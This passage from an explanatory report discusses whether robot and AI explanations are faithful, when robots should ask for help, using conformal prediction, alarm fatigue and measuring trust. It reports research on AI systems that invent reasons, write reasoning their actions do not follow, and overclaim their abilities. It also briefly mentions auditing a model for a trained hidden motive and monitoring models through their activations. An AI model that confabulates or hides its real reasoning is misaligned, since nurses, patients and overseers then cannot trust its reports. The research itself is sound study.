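Logs can help answer the many questions that aren't about reasons, such as when the robot arrived or which drawer it opened. Wachowiak and colleagues describe a system by Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues that stores a robot's log entries in a database. When someone asks a question, the system retrieves the entries that seem most relevant, and a language model turns them into an answer.

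The quality of the answer depends on what the log records. If the log contains "14:02:07, stop, hand-tracking confidence 0.31, minimum 0.50", the model can explain the stop. If it contains only "14:02:07, stop", the model may invent a reason, perhaps that the robot paused to make sure the patient was comfortable. Wachowiak and colleagues warn about such confabulation, and recommend working out what people are likely to ask so that engineers can log the right information. The model might also retrieve the wrong entry. If the arm stopped five times during a scan, it might correctly explain a different stop from the one the person asked about.

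Some vision-language-action models write their reasons before they move, a method called chain-of-thought reasoning. DeepThinkVLA, which researchers have tested in simulation, takes in camera images and an instruction, and writes a few sentences about the scene and what to do next. It then produces a sequence of ten small movements and starts again. The text may not be a true explanation of the movement. It feeds into the movement, but so do the camera images, so the network could write one thing and act on something else.

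### Testing whether the stated reason is the real one

Researchers can test faithfulness by changing the stated reason, or the input it cites, and checking whether the action changes to match. With the delivery robot, an engineer could cut the expected wait from 120 seconds to 20. The short route would then take 60 seconds, so a robot that chose the faster route would switch to it. If the robot kept taking the long route, the wait was not the reason, or not the only one. With a network that writes before it acts, researchers can also keep the images the same and replace "grasp the bowl" with "release the bowl".

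Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish faithful reasoning, which reflects how the network chose its action, from functional reasoning, which improves performance whether or not it reflects that choice. Under their strictest definition of faithfulness, what a vehicle senses may affect its actions only through the reasoning text. If someone changes that text from "keep lane" to "turn right", the car must turn right, whatever its cameras show.

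DeepThinkVLA falls well short of that standard. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared what the model wrote about grasping or releasing objects with what its simulated gripper then did. The gripper moved as stated 9.0% of the time, moved the opposite way 14.9% of the time, and otherwise moved no more than 2 millimetres. Some of those near-still cases may not be errors, since a gripper that is already closed can't close again. But when it moved farther than that, it went in the stated direction only about 38% of the time, less than the 50% expected by chance.

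Karnik and colleagues then replaced the text. Over the same 100 simulated attempts, the robot succeeded in 86% with its own reasoning, 91% when the researchers reversed the stated action, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no reasoning at all. None of the differences was statistically significant, although with 100 attempts the test could have missed an effect of up to about 10 percentage points. The gibberish did change 22% of the gripper commands the researchers compared, so the network responded to the text but didn't follow its meaning.

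Correcting the text didn't make the robot more successful either. Karnik and colleagues trained a separate model to spot errors as DeepThinkVLA wrote and steer it towards accurate statements. The share of correct statements about whether the robot was holding something rose from 69% to 90%, as judged by another AI model, but the robot's success rate barely changed, from 78.9% to 78.3%. A robot can therefore describe the scene correctly without acting on that description.

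*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* reports a very different result for the same network. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, swapped the names of objects in the instruction, the reasoning or both, so that "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". They ran 600 simulated attempts in each condition, spread over ten tasks, and counted how often the robot did the original task:

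| | Correct reasoning | Wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct instruction | 97.3% | 76.5% |
| Wrong instruction | 59.3% | 11.5% |

When the instruction was wrong, supplying the correct reasoning raised success from 11.5% to 59.3%, with an improvement on all ten tasks, so the text must have influenced the action. Trinh and colleagues had expected correct reasoning to bring success within 5 to 15 percentage points of normal, but it remained 38 points below normal.

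The choice of tasks probably explains much of the disagreement. Trinh and colleagues used ten tasks set in a single scene, so the robot couldn't tell from the images which one to do. When they swapped object names in the reasoning for other groups of tasks, where the scene revealed more of the goal, success fell by only 3 to 6 points. Karnik and colleagues mixed all these kinds of task and always gave the correct instruction. The network seems to rely on the object names in its text mainly when it has little other information about the task. A hospital that found a robot's explanations faithful in one task therefore couldn't assume they would be faithful in another.

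Other networks follow their text much more closely. Trinh and colleagues cite a test of the robot model GraspVLA in which the reasoning described a different task from the instruction. The robot completed the task described in its reasoning in 94% of trials and never completed the instructed one. This is good evidence that the text controls the robot's movements, but it would be alarming at a bedside, where a mistake in the text could override a nurse's order. DeepThinkVLA can succeed even when its reasoning is false, which makes its behaviour more robust but its explanations less useful.

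Driving offers a clearer example of written reasoning affecting actions. The driving model Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it should accelerate through a junction because the light for traffic going straight was green, although its own left-turn arrow was yellow. When Karnik and colleagues substituted reasoning that mentioned the arrow, the model slowed towards a stop. In 300 difficult simulated drives, guiding its reasoning towards accurate statements reduced the share of drives with a collision from 15.3% to 10.7%.

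The same model, Alpamayo 1.5, did badly when Foutter and colleagues used an AI image tool to add hazards such as fires, falling cyclists and oncoming vehicles to 66 driving scenes. Another AI model judged the responses, and Alpamayo's reasoning and planned path were both appropriate and matched each other in only 4.6% of cases. These results are compatible if Alpamayo tends to follow its text once written, but the text often misses the hazard. In one scene, though, it noticed a cyclist and wrote that it would yield, then steered without slowing down.

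Foutter and colleagues also trained a planner to be more consistent. A critic model checked whether the planner's description matched the scene, whether its justification followed from the description, and whether its decision and path followed from the justification. On driving data from Germany, the planner passed all these checks in 61% of cases, compared with 43% for a planner trained only to predict the path accurately, but its path error was about 4% larger. With the added hazards, it responded properly in 7.6% of cases. That is about five scenes, compared with three for Alpamayo 1.5, which is too few to show much.

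A consistent explanation may still be unfaithful, because a network can generate an explanation in which each step agrees with the next but compute its action some other way, as Foutter and colleagues acknowledge. All these tests used simulations or driving scenes, so they can't show how faithful a clinical robot's explanations would be.

### Why false explanations are hard to notice

When a rule-based explanation fails, people can often see that something is missing, because the robot shows an error code or a sentence with a blank where the reason should be. A language model can fill that blank with an invented reason that reads as smoothly as one based on a complete log. A patient can't see the camera's confidence score, so she can judge only whether the explanation is clear and fits what she saw, and an invented reason may meet both criteria.

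Speaking in the first person makes this worse. When a colleague says "I went back because the picture was blurred", we assume she knows why she did it. A robot's language model may have no connection to the controller that moved the arm, in which case its explanation is a guess, much like a bystander's. Yet people in the study by Kopecka and Such expected phrases like "I noticed" and "I wanted".

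Developers don't always give the language model the facts it would need to avoid such mistakes. In *Why did My Robot Just Change Personality?*, Ashok, Babel and colleagues (2026) reviewed the standing instructions that researchers gave language models in ten studies of talking robots. Nine of the ten defined the robot's identity or role. None specified what the robot could sense or physically do, and none told the model to disclose to users that a language model was producing the robot's words. Without information about whether the robot has a camera, a model can easily write "I saw you move". Ashok and colleagues warn that this produces fluent but misleading conversation, though they didn't test how often people notice.

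Another approach examines the numbers a model computes internally, called activations, instead of what it writes. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that uses two extra copies of a language model. One turns an activation into text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, on the theory that the text must then contain much of the information in the activation.

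The training rewards explanations from which the model's internal numbers can be rebuilt, whether or not the explanations are true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) states that the training doesn't explicitly encourage faithful explanations, although they did become more informative as it went on. They sometimes contain invented details, such as a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the conversation. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and checks them by other methods. In one test, auditors tried to uncover a hidden motive that AI developers had trained into a model. Those who used the method succeeded 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for those who had only other tools.

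By December 2026 Anthropic was using tools that translate a model's internal activity into text as a basis for monitoring its models in production. The company's interpretability team still judged these tools not yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Lindsey also reports growing concern that developers will learn less from models' written reasoning as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. All this work is on language models. Robot controllers use similar networks, so the translation method might work on them too, but it generates hundreds of word fragments to translate each activation, which would be slow for an arm that is already moving.

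### Should hospitals insist on controllers they can inspect?

If explanations of complex networks are unreliable, hospitals could instead use simpler controllers that engineers can read. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the general case in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black-box ones. She argued that an explanation can't match a black box perfectly, because if it did, it would be the model itself and nobody would need the black box. She also disputed that interpretable models must be less accurate.

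Rules are useful in robots because engineers can work out what a rule will do in situations nobody has tested. If a controller cuts power whenever the probe presses harder than a set force, engineers know it will do so for a frail patient as well as a healthy volunteer, provided the force sensor works.

Also in 2019, the philosopher Alex John London replied to calls for explainable medical AI by pointing out that medicine often does without explanations. Doctors have prescribed lithium for decades without fully understanding how it stabilises mood, because trials showed that it works. Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in 2021 that current explanation methods couldn't reliably justify individual decisions, and that thorough validation was a better safeguard. On this view, a patient should prefer a black-box needle robot that finds the vein 98 times in 100 to a readable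 one that finds it 90 times. DeepThinkVLA's results give this some support, because a reader would have learned little from its reasoning about whether it would succeed, and much more from a count of its successes.

Using a readable controller may reduce a robot's performance, depending on the task. It may make no difference when choosing between two corridors, because the delivery robot's arithmetic is already simple enough to print. Finding a vein in an ultrasound image is harder, because nobody has managed to write down good rules for what a vein looks like in every arm. Even a robot with a readable plan will usually use a neural network to interpret its camera images, so it may still be unclear how the robot got the information that triggers its rules.

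Testing also takes more scans when failures are rare. To be 95% confident that a serious failure happens less than once in 1,000 scans, a manufacturer needs about 3,000 scans in a row without one. If an update changes how the network behaves, the old scans provide little evidence about the new version. Readable rules help most here, but an engineer can understand a rule perfectly and still fail to foresee a patient for whom it is wrong.

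The comparison with lithium also doesn't hold at the bedside. A nurse watching a robot arm has to decide whether to stop it now, and she can't tell from a 98% success rate whether this is one of the 2% of cases in which it fails. She could tell from the robot's explanation if it were faithful, but a false explanation would be worse than none because it might persuade her to let the arm continue. London's argument is therefore stronger for a hospital deciding which robot to buy than for someone deciding whether to interrupt it.

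Designers can use a black box for some of a robot's decisions and readable rules for others. For example, a neural network could find the vein and propose an angle for the needle, while readable rules limit the needle's depth, speed and force and determine when to withdraw it. Engineers could check the rules by reading them and test the network by its results. If the robot withdrew the needle because the force had reached its limit, it could truthfully say so. If the patient asked why it had chosen that angle, the robot should say that it can't explain the choice, rather than use a language model to make up a reason.

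## How can a robot recognise and disclose its limits?

Designers can prepare a robot to disclose the limits they already know about, such as being unable to explain its choice of needle angle or to lift a person. Limits that arise during a task are harder to disclose. If a nurse asks a ward robot to fetch a specimen tube, the robot may be unsure which one to bring because two tubes match the request. It may also misread a smudged label, assign a high probability to the wrong tube and set off without reporting any doubt.

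A robot can disclose a fixed limit or temporary uncertainty while it is working, but not an error it hasn't detected. Its operators can only warn people about such errors beforehand, for example by telling staff how often the robot fetched the wrong tube in testing.

Robots often go ahead even when a limit is obvious. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) gave six vision-language models, which interpret images and text together, 6,069 instructions that a robot with only a camera and a gripper should not simply carry out. Some required an ability the robot lacked, such as smelling an orange. Others were ambiguous, such as those that mentioned "the wooden block" when there were several. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, held back on 39.0% of the instructions, and Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a model built for robots, on 16.5%. The models did worst when several objects matched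 the description, as with two similar tubes, and held back only 2.6% of the time in those cases.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, found the same weakness in answers to questions. They showed 50 people videos of homes and collected 500 questions the viewers might ask a robot. Of these, 32.4% lacked the context needed for an answer. In the full test, the best model recognised 42.79% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 91.17% for humans. In one example, an elderly person asks whether the bathroom floor is wet, and the robot answers that it is dry even though it hasn't been in the bathroom.

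When Yeke and colleagues told Gemini Robotics that it could hold back and gave it an example of each type of limit, it held back on 93.6% of a sample of 1,000 instructions, up from 18.2%. But a robot that refused everything would have scored 100%, so the figure doesn't show how many reasonable requests Gemini Robotics would also turn down. More reasoning made the GPT-5.4 models less likely to hold back, perhaps because they found workarounds. Newer models may do better.

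### Estimating doubt

Allowing a robot to hold back helps little unless it can tell when its choice is likely to be wrong. The simplest estimate is the probability that its neural network gives each option before selecting one. Engineers can also ask the model to state its confidence, or run it several times and count how often it gives the same answer. An estimate is calibrated if, for example, about 80 out of 100 tubes given a probability of 80% are the right ones.

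Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, tested confidence estimates from modestly sized open vision-language models. They made a simulated robot fail for reasons they had chosen, such as a weak grip or a slippery object, and asked the models for the cause. One model gave its confidence as 50 out of 100 for every failed grasp. Another gave 100, even when it answered that the cause could not be determined. Refusals to name a cause were no more reliable. When the researchers moved the "cannot be determined" option from last to first in the list, the share of failed grasps for which one model chose it fell from 100% to between 3% and 6%.

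The models also lacked the right data. Pathak and Krishna trained classifiers to identify why a grasp had failed. Those that used images identified the cause of at most 55% of failures, but one that used force readings from the wrist and gripper reached 99%. When the researchers gave the six models a ten-line summary of those readings, four did better than they would have by always guessing the most common cause. A robot that has dropped a tube should therefore check its force sensors before it interrupts a nurse.

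Vision-language-action models pose a further problem because they produce movements rather than a short list of options. *VLAConf* (2026) describes a method that scores how well the robot's situation matches successful demonstrations, then uses recorded successes and failures to convert the score into a probability of success. *CalVLA* (2026) describes training the controller's own confidence on task outcomes, without a separate failure detector, and recommends evaluating confidence and performance together. A controller could get better at predicting its failures without failing less often.

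### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that can turn unreliable confidence figures into a rule for when to ask. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied it to robots that plan with language models, in a system called KnowNo. The model's probabilities don't have to be calibrated, because the method checks them against cases where people know the right answer. For the specimen tube, it would work like this:

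1. The hospital collects 99 typical requests and records which tube was the right one each time.
2. For each request, engineers subtract the probability the model gave to the right tube from 1. The result is the nonconformity score. A right tube with a probability of 0.95 scores 0.05, and one with 0.30 scores 0.70.
3. They choose an error allowance, here 10%, and sort the scores from smallest to largest. The threshold is the score at position (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.10) = 90, rounded up if it isn't a whole number. Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.72.
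4. When a new request arrives, the robot scores every option in the same way and keeps those at or below 0.72. These are the options with a probability of at least 0.28.
5. If one option remains, the robot fetches that tube. If more than one remains, it asks.

Now the nurse says, "Bring me the purple-topped tube."

| Option | Probability | Score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purple-topped tube in the rack | 0.55 | 0.45 | Yes |
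| Purple-topped tube by the sink | 0.33 | 0.67 | Yes |
| Pink-topped tube in the rack | 0.08 | 0.92 | No |
| None of these | 0.04 | 0.96 | No |

Two options remain, so the robot asks whether she means the tube in the rack or the one by the sink. If she had mentioned the rack, the model might have given the first tube a probability of 0.93, and the robot would have fetched it without asking. Occasionally the probabilities are so evenly spread that no option reaches 0.28, and KnowNo asks for help then too.

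The 90th score works as a threshold because the new request can be treated as the 100th case. If the request comes from the same conditions as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. Its score therefore has a 90% chance of being in the first 90, in which case the robot keeps the right tube.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% guarantee is an average over requests like the calibration ones, so a particular patient's chance may be higher or lower. Suppose the robot keeps the right tube in 95% of 900 daytime requests but only 45% of 100 night requests, when the light is poor. That is 855 + 45 = 900 of the 1,000 requests, or exactly 90%, even though the robot serves the night patients badly.

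The average also covers all the calibration sets the hospital might have collected, but the hospital has only one. With 99 cases in that set, the true rate would usually be between 83% and 95%. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and adjusted the threshold so they could be 99% sure of reaching their target.

None of this applies to a ward that differs from the one where the data were collected. A children's ward, for example, may use smaller tubes, and its staff may use different words to ask for them, so the hospital would have to collect new cases there.

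The robot can still be wrong when it has only one option left. If a second purple-topped tube is hidden behind a box, the robot may keep only the visible one and set off without asking. Conformal prediction limits the average rate of such errors but can't identify which requests are affected. Ren and colleagues also assume that the robot has an accurate description of the objects around it, that its arm can carry out the plan and that the person answers correctly.

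### From KnowNo to the methods of 2026

In one of the KnowNo experiments, a real robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, but the model had been told only some of them. The target was 75% success. The robot completed 74% of the tasks with help and 38% without, but it asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. In an office kitchen, the robot chose the right plan 87% of the time but completed the task only 76% of the time, so some tasks failed even after it had understood the request.

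Ren and colleagues also tried a weaker language model, GPT-3.5, on the kitchen requests. It still met the planning target, but it needed help with 86% of the requests, compared with 67% for the original model. A weaker model can therefore keep the guarantee by asking for help more often.

*CoFineLLM* (2025) reports that training a robot's language model with conformal prediction in mind left fewer options per request and meant the robot needed help less often. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops KnowNo's assumption that the arm can do whatever the planner chooses. Its system predicts the results of several possible movements, describes them in words and adds "none of the above". If several descriptions remain, the robot asks what the person meant. On a ward, it might ask which tube a nurse wants. If only "none of the above" remains, as might happen when the robot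 can't reach a shelf, it asks someone to guide the arm.

When Yuan and colleagues used the model's raw confidence, its overconfidence led to long lists of options and needless questions. Asking it to reason step by step made this worse, with clarification rates close to 100% in some tests. The model did better when it first listed what the person might have meant and then judged each movement against each possibility. In a task with a cup, people had to intervene in 6% of the robot's steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and decided when to intervene. Asking questions raised success on ambiguous requests by 15 percentage points, but that is only three more successes in 20 trials.

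Longer tasks need a stricter rule. A robot with a 90% chance of keeping the right option at each of five independent steps would keep it at all five only 59% of the time. KnowNo deals with this by scoring a whole plan by its worst step. Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026), in *ENCP*, extended the idea to robots that follow spoken or written directions through a building, where routes vary in length and each turn changes what the robot sees next. In simulation, they varied how readily the robot asked for help:

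| How often the robot asked | Routes completed |
|---|---|
| Never | 71.2% |
| 6.4% | 76.9% |
| 32.3% | 91.1% |
| 68.7% | 98.8% |

The fourth row has more than twice as many questions as the third, but failures fall from 8.9% to 1.2%. The extra questions might be justified for blood samples but not for clean towels. The simulated helper never made a mistake and knew the whole building, so help from real staff would probably improve the results less. When Feliren and colleagues calibrated the method in some buildings and tested it in others, coverage of whole routes fell below the target in all but one combination of model and task.

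Engineers can apply the same mathematics to a robot's uncertainty about where a person will move. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) reports that its predicted regions had a median volume 7.6 times smaller than those from a safety standard's model, which assumes that people may move at a constant speed in any direction. With a smaller region to avoid, a robot could work near someone with fewer needless stops.

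### When is a question worth the interruption?

Pathak and Krishna offer a way to decide whether a robot should ask for help after a failure or act on its own diagnosis. In their example, a correct repair carries a penalty of 1 unit, a wrong repair adds another 10, and asking a person adds 3 for the attention it takes. The person gives the right answer 80% of the time, an unhelpful one 15% and a wrong one 5%. If the robot's own diagnosis is right 40% of the time, the average penalty is 7.0 for acting and 5.4 for asking, so it should ask. If its diagnosis is right 80% of the time, the averages are 3.0 for acting and 4.8 for asking, so it should act. The two are equal when its diagnosis is right about 59% of the time.

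On a ward, a mistake with a specimen might carry a penalty of 100 units instead of 10. The same formula would then have the robot ask unless it was at least 91% likely to be right. None of the models in the study adjusted properly when the researchers changed the stated penalty for asking a question, and some asked every time, whatever the penalty. Pathak and Krishna therefore recommend basing the decision on measured accuracy and stated penalties, and ignoring the model's own confidence.

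Some measures reward robots too much for not asking questions. *PACT* (2026) proposes dividing a robot's accuracy by 1 plus the number of questions per step. A robot that is right 90% of the time and asks at every second step scores 0.9 ÷ 1.5 = 0.60. One that is right 70% of the time and never asks scores higher, at 0.70. That ranking may suit a robot that tidies a living room, but hospitals should not use it to choose a robot that handles specimens.

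The best evidence on how clinicians respond to frequent interruptions comes from software alerts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed over a million reminders sent to 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. For each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder. Acceptance fell by 10% for every 5-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. The number of patients clinicians saw made no difference, and their responses to newly introduced reminders didn't fade over the following months.

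These are associations, so something else about clinicians who received more reminders could explain part of the effect. Still, they suggest that a robot should store a nurse's answer instead of asking her the same question about the same patient an hour later.

*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* notes that clinicians may override more than 90% of medication alerts, and warns that false alarms can make overriding a habit. But *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that an override may be a sound decision about a duplicate message or a known exception. Researchers often infer alert fatigue from overrides alone, which is one reason *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* describes the concept as poorly understood and inconsistently measured.

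Devices on hospital wards involve the same trade-off. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (Shaw, Shaw and Janes, 2026), a review of 67 studies, found that wearable monitors helped staff notice deterioration earlier but also contributed to alarm overload. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) warns that staff may disable even a very capable system if its alerts add to their mental load. It recommends counting false alarms per day as well as measuring accuracy.

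A doctor can dismiss a drug alert and carry on prescribing, but if a nurse ignores a robot's question, the tube stays where it is. If she is in a hurry, she may pick the first option just to get the robot moving. That would undermine the conformal guarantee, which depends on her answering correctly.

Clarifying questions can also make people less careful. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who answered a text assistant's clarifying questions felt better understood and saw less need to double-check the result. They didn't rate the assistant's responses as significantly more useful or trust it significantly more. Feeling less need to check is good only if the robot has become more accurate.

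### Numbers, words and introductions

A robot could show its confidence as a number, such as "83% sure", but this helps only if the number is calibrated. A 10% error allowance in conformal prediction doesn't make the robot 90% sure of the tube in its gripper, so a screen showing "90%" would mislead the nurse. Even a calibrated number wouldn't help her decide what to check.

A robot can explain in plain words why it is unsure. For example, "I can see two purple-topped tubes. Which one do you want?" gives the reason for the doubt and a way to settle it. For older people, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend short prompts and clear confirmation phrases, which often work better than complex dialogue.

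The robot also has to understand the reply. In Pathak and Krishna's simulation, four models reached 70% to 81% accuracy after a single question when the helper named the cause in the same words as the robot's list. When the helper described what had happened, such as by saying that the object kept sliding out of the fingers, the accuracy of two of the four models fell from 79% to 54% and from 77% to 48%. A robot that offers a choice and repeats the answer back gives the nurse a chance to catch such a misunderstanding.

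A robot can tell patients its fixed limits when it introduces itself, for example by saying "I can bring you things and call a nurse. I can't lift you or catch you if you fall." To help a language model state such limits correctly, Ashok and colleagues propose a template for its standing instructions. One part lists what the robot can sense and do, and another covers how it should respond when information is missing or something fails. They present the template as a design aid and haven't tested whether it helps patients understand more accurately what the robot can do.

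People may forget such an introduction by the next day, and a visitor may never hear it. The robot's abilities can also change. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend that a system that loses its network connection should clearly show which services are delayed or unavailable. It also makes sense for a robot to repeat a limit when it matters. For example, if a patient reaches for its arm to pull himself up, it should tell him then that the arm can't take his weight.

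### Should a robot show what it heard?

Some robots display what they have perceived, so that people can spot mistakes. Pepper, a humanoid robot with a tablet on its chest, normally shows a transcript of what its speech recognition has picked up. Rudaz and Licoppe (2025), in *Should robots display what they hear?*, studied recordings of people talking to Pepper at a science museum in Paris. Eye-tracking showed that, as a conversation went on, people looked more at the tablet and less at the robot's head and gestures.

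Rudaz and Licoppe then analysed two video fragments in detail. In each, people accepted something the robot said or did, such as a handshake, as a suitable response until they read the transcript and saw that the robot had misheard them. They then treated the same behaviour as an error.

In ordinary conversation, people cannot read what the other person has heard, so they judge from the response whether they have been understood. If someone in a noisy room misses a greeting but happens to say hello back, neither person needs to correct anything. Rudaz and Licoppe argue that the robot's transcript changed what counted as understanding, from whether the two sides' actions fitted together to whether the robot had the right words. They also cite researchers who found that a medical robot inspired more comfort and trust when it announced its actions. The same researchers later suggested that revealing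 the robot's real abilities and processing might hinder interaction, because much of what makes human conversation smooth goes unsaid.

Two fragments can show that a transcript may have this effect, but not how often. The argument is also strongest for small talk, where a response that fits by luck does no harm. If the robot hears "bed nine" as "bed five", it may set off without any sign of a mistake, and the nurse needs to see the error before it reaches the wrong patient. A reasonable compromise would be to display the details that determine the action, such as the tube, the patient and the destination, and leave out transcripts of greetings.

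### Correcting a false impression

A robot's design can contradict what it says about its limits. Its face and fluent speech can lead people to overestimate its abilities, and a warm voice may suggest that the robot has noticed how they feel. Ashok and colleagues also cite evidence that adding an interface, such as a screen, can make a robot seem more competent.

Subtle corrections may not work. Ashok and colleagues gathered the views of 27 experts in human–robot interaction, who doubted that people reliably notice small cues in a robot's behaviour. A slight hesitation in the robot's voice is therefore a poor way to tell a patient that it can't see her drip.

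Explicit corrections can change how people judge a robot, as Pepper's transcript did. In another experiment with Pepper, described by Rudaz and Licoppe, several results were better when a tablet displayed the robot's perceptions, goals and current actions, but people rated the robot's communication skills higher when the tablet was blank. A lower rating isn't necessarily more accurate. For example, someone may decide that a robot is a poor listener and still assume that it would notice if she fell.

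To find out whether a correction has worked, researchers would have to ask people what the robot can do, check their answers, and watch whether they still rely on abilities it lacks. Meanwhile, designers can at least make a robot's movements match what it says. For example, a robot that tells a patient its camera is off shouldn't keep following her with its eyes.

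## Does more transparency lead to the right amount of trust?

Telling people about a robot's actions, reasons and limits is useful if it leads them to rely on the robot when it is right and stop it when it is wrong. But a patient may still lean on a robot's arm after it tells her that it can't support her weight. Few experiments directly test whether transparency leads people to rely on robots appropriately, because asking people how much they trust a robot is much easier than finding out how much trust it deserves.

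### Measuring trust

Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) pooled 90 studies, 60 of which measured trust with surveys. In robotics, researchers often use the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, in which people rate from 0 to 7 how well words such as "competent" or "ethical" fit the robot. These ratings are quick to collect. The ratings for honesty and good intent make up "moral trust".

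Some words in the trust questionnaire can cause problems, though. The latest version counts "transparent" as part of moral trust, so if a more transparent robot earns more moral trust, some of the increase may only show that people noticed the transparency. In *A case study in designing trustworthy interactions*, Zhong, Fraile and colleagues (2023) had to drop "predictable" from the reliability scale because people's ratings of it were almost unrelated to their ratings of the other words on that scale.

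Researchers can also observe reliance, for example by counting how often people override the robot or timing how long they wait before stepping in. Asking people what they would do is a poor substitute. When researchers gave pilots false automated alerts telling them to shut down an engine, every pilot did so, although the same pilots said in interviews that they would only have reduced its power to idle. But people may rely on a robot for reasons other than trust, such as a heavy workload or a manager who expects them to use it.

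Researchers can record physiological signals, such as heart rate and the change in skin conductance caused by slight sweating, throughout a scan without interrupting it. These signals show how aroused someone is, but not why. A cold probe on a swollen knuckle may raise a patient's heart rate however much she trusts the robot, and a patient who hasn't noticed a problem may be calm. So even if a talking avatar calms people during a robotic ultrasound scan, they may still trust the robot too much or too little.

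The three kinds of measurement can also depend on different features of a robot. *Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?* (Christoforakos, Gallucci and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment by Kulms and Kopp with a computer partner. Humanlike features raised the trust people reported, but the quality of the partner's advice seemed to have more effect on whether they followed it.

### The TOROS questionnaire

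Until recently, researchers also lacked a standard way to measure whether people found a robot transparent. Angelopoulos and colleagues developed TOROS to fill this gap and published it in December 2025, after testing it on 1,223 people. They wrote 64 statements, had 322 people rate them from 1 to 7, and removed those that overlapped or fitted poorly. The 26 that remained form three factors, or groups of statements that people tend to answer alike:

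- **Illegibility** (10 statements), such as "I am unsure what the robot does."
- **Explainability** (7 statements), such as "The robot provides clear explanations for its actions."
- **Predictability** (9 statements), such as "The robot's next steps are clear to me."

The 322 people in this first experiment each saw one of eight illustrated scenarios about a robot on its way to a charging station. The robot's explainability, legibility and predictability were each either high or low. Raising any of the three increased acceptance of the robot and trust in its performance. Explainability and legibility also increased moral trust, but predictability did not. None had a significant effect on anxiety, which is unsurprising because people reading about a robot going to recharge have less reason to be anxious than a patient with a probe on her hand.

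The scores also influenced each other. Giving an explanation accounted for about 12% of the variation in predictability scores that other factors left unexplained, whereas making the robot's behaviour more predictable accounted for only about 7%. An explanation can apparently make people feel they know what the robot will do next. TOROS measures that feeling, so researchers have to test people to find out whether they can actually predict the robot, as Cohen and colleagues did with the robot dog. An unfaithful explanation could also score well if it were clear.

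In the second experiment, 901 people answered questions in English, German or Italian after watching a video of either a more or a less transparent version of the humanoid robot Pepper. The table shows the difference between the two groups in standard deviations, which measure how much people's scores typically vary. The last column converts this difference into the chance that a random viewer of the more transparent robot would differ in the stated direction from a random viewer of the less transparent one, assuming the scores follow a bell curve.

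| Measure | Difference (standard deviations) | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Higher perceived transparency | 1.99 | 92% |
| Higher performance trust | 0.73 | 70% |
| Higher acceptance | 0.44 | 62% |
| Higher moral trust | 0.38 | 61% |
| Lower anxiety | 0.30 | 58% |

Nearly everyone noticed the transparency, but it had a much smaller effect on trust. Performance trust differed more between Italian and German participants, by 0.96 standard deviations. Some of that difference may come from how people use rating scales or how the words translate, so a hospital in Munich has no reason to worry just because its patients give a robot lower scores than patients in Milan do.

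Neither experiment required people to decide whether to accept the robot's actions, so the results show that transparency can raise trust, but not whether the extra trust was deserved.

### When more trust lets more errors through

An invented example shows why the difference matters. A ward robot proposes 100 actions, 90 right and 10 wrong, and staff accept or reject each one. At first they accept 80 of the right actions and 8 of the wrong ones. After the robot starts giving explanations, they accept 88 of the right actions and 9 of the wrong ones. A decision is correct if staff accept a right action or reject a wrong one, so correct decisions rise from 80 + 2 = 82 to 88 + 1 = 89, but one more error reaches a patient.

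Now compare a different kind of explanation that doesn't make staff any readier to accept right actions but helps them spot 8 of the 10 errors:

| | Right actions accepted | Wrong actions accepted | All actions accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 80 | 8 | 88 | 82 |
| Reassuring explanations | 88 | 9 | 97 | 89 |
| Error-revealing explanations | 80 | 2 | 82 | 88 |

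The reassuring explanations lead to the most correct decisions, by a margin of one. They also produce the most reliance, and probably the highest trust ratings. But staff who accepted everything without checking would make 90 correct decisions, more than in any row of the table, and would let all 10 errors through.

The better choice depends on how much worse it is to accept a wrong action than to reject a right one. If rejecting a right action does 1 unit of harm and accepting a wrong one does *w* units, the total harm is 10 + 8*w* without explanations and 2 + 9*w* with reassuring ones, so reassuring explanations are better only when *w* is below 8. They are an improvement for clean towels, where a mistake is little worse than a delay. For medicines, *w* might be 100. The total would then rise from 810 to 902 with reassuring explanations and fall to 210 with error-revealing ones.

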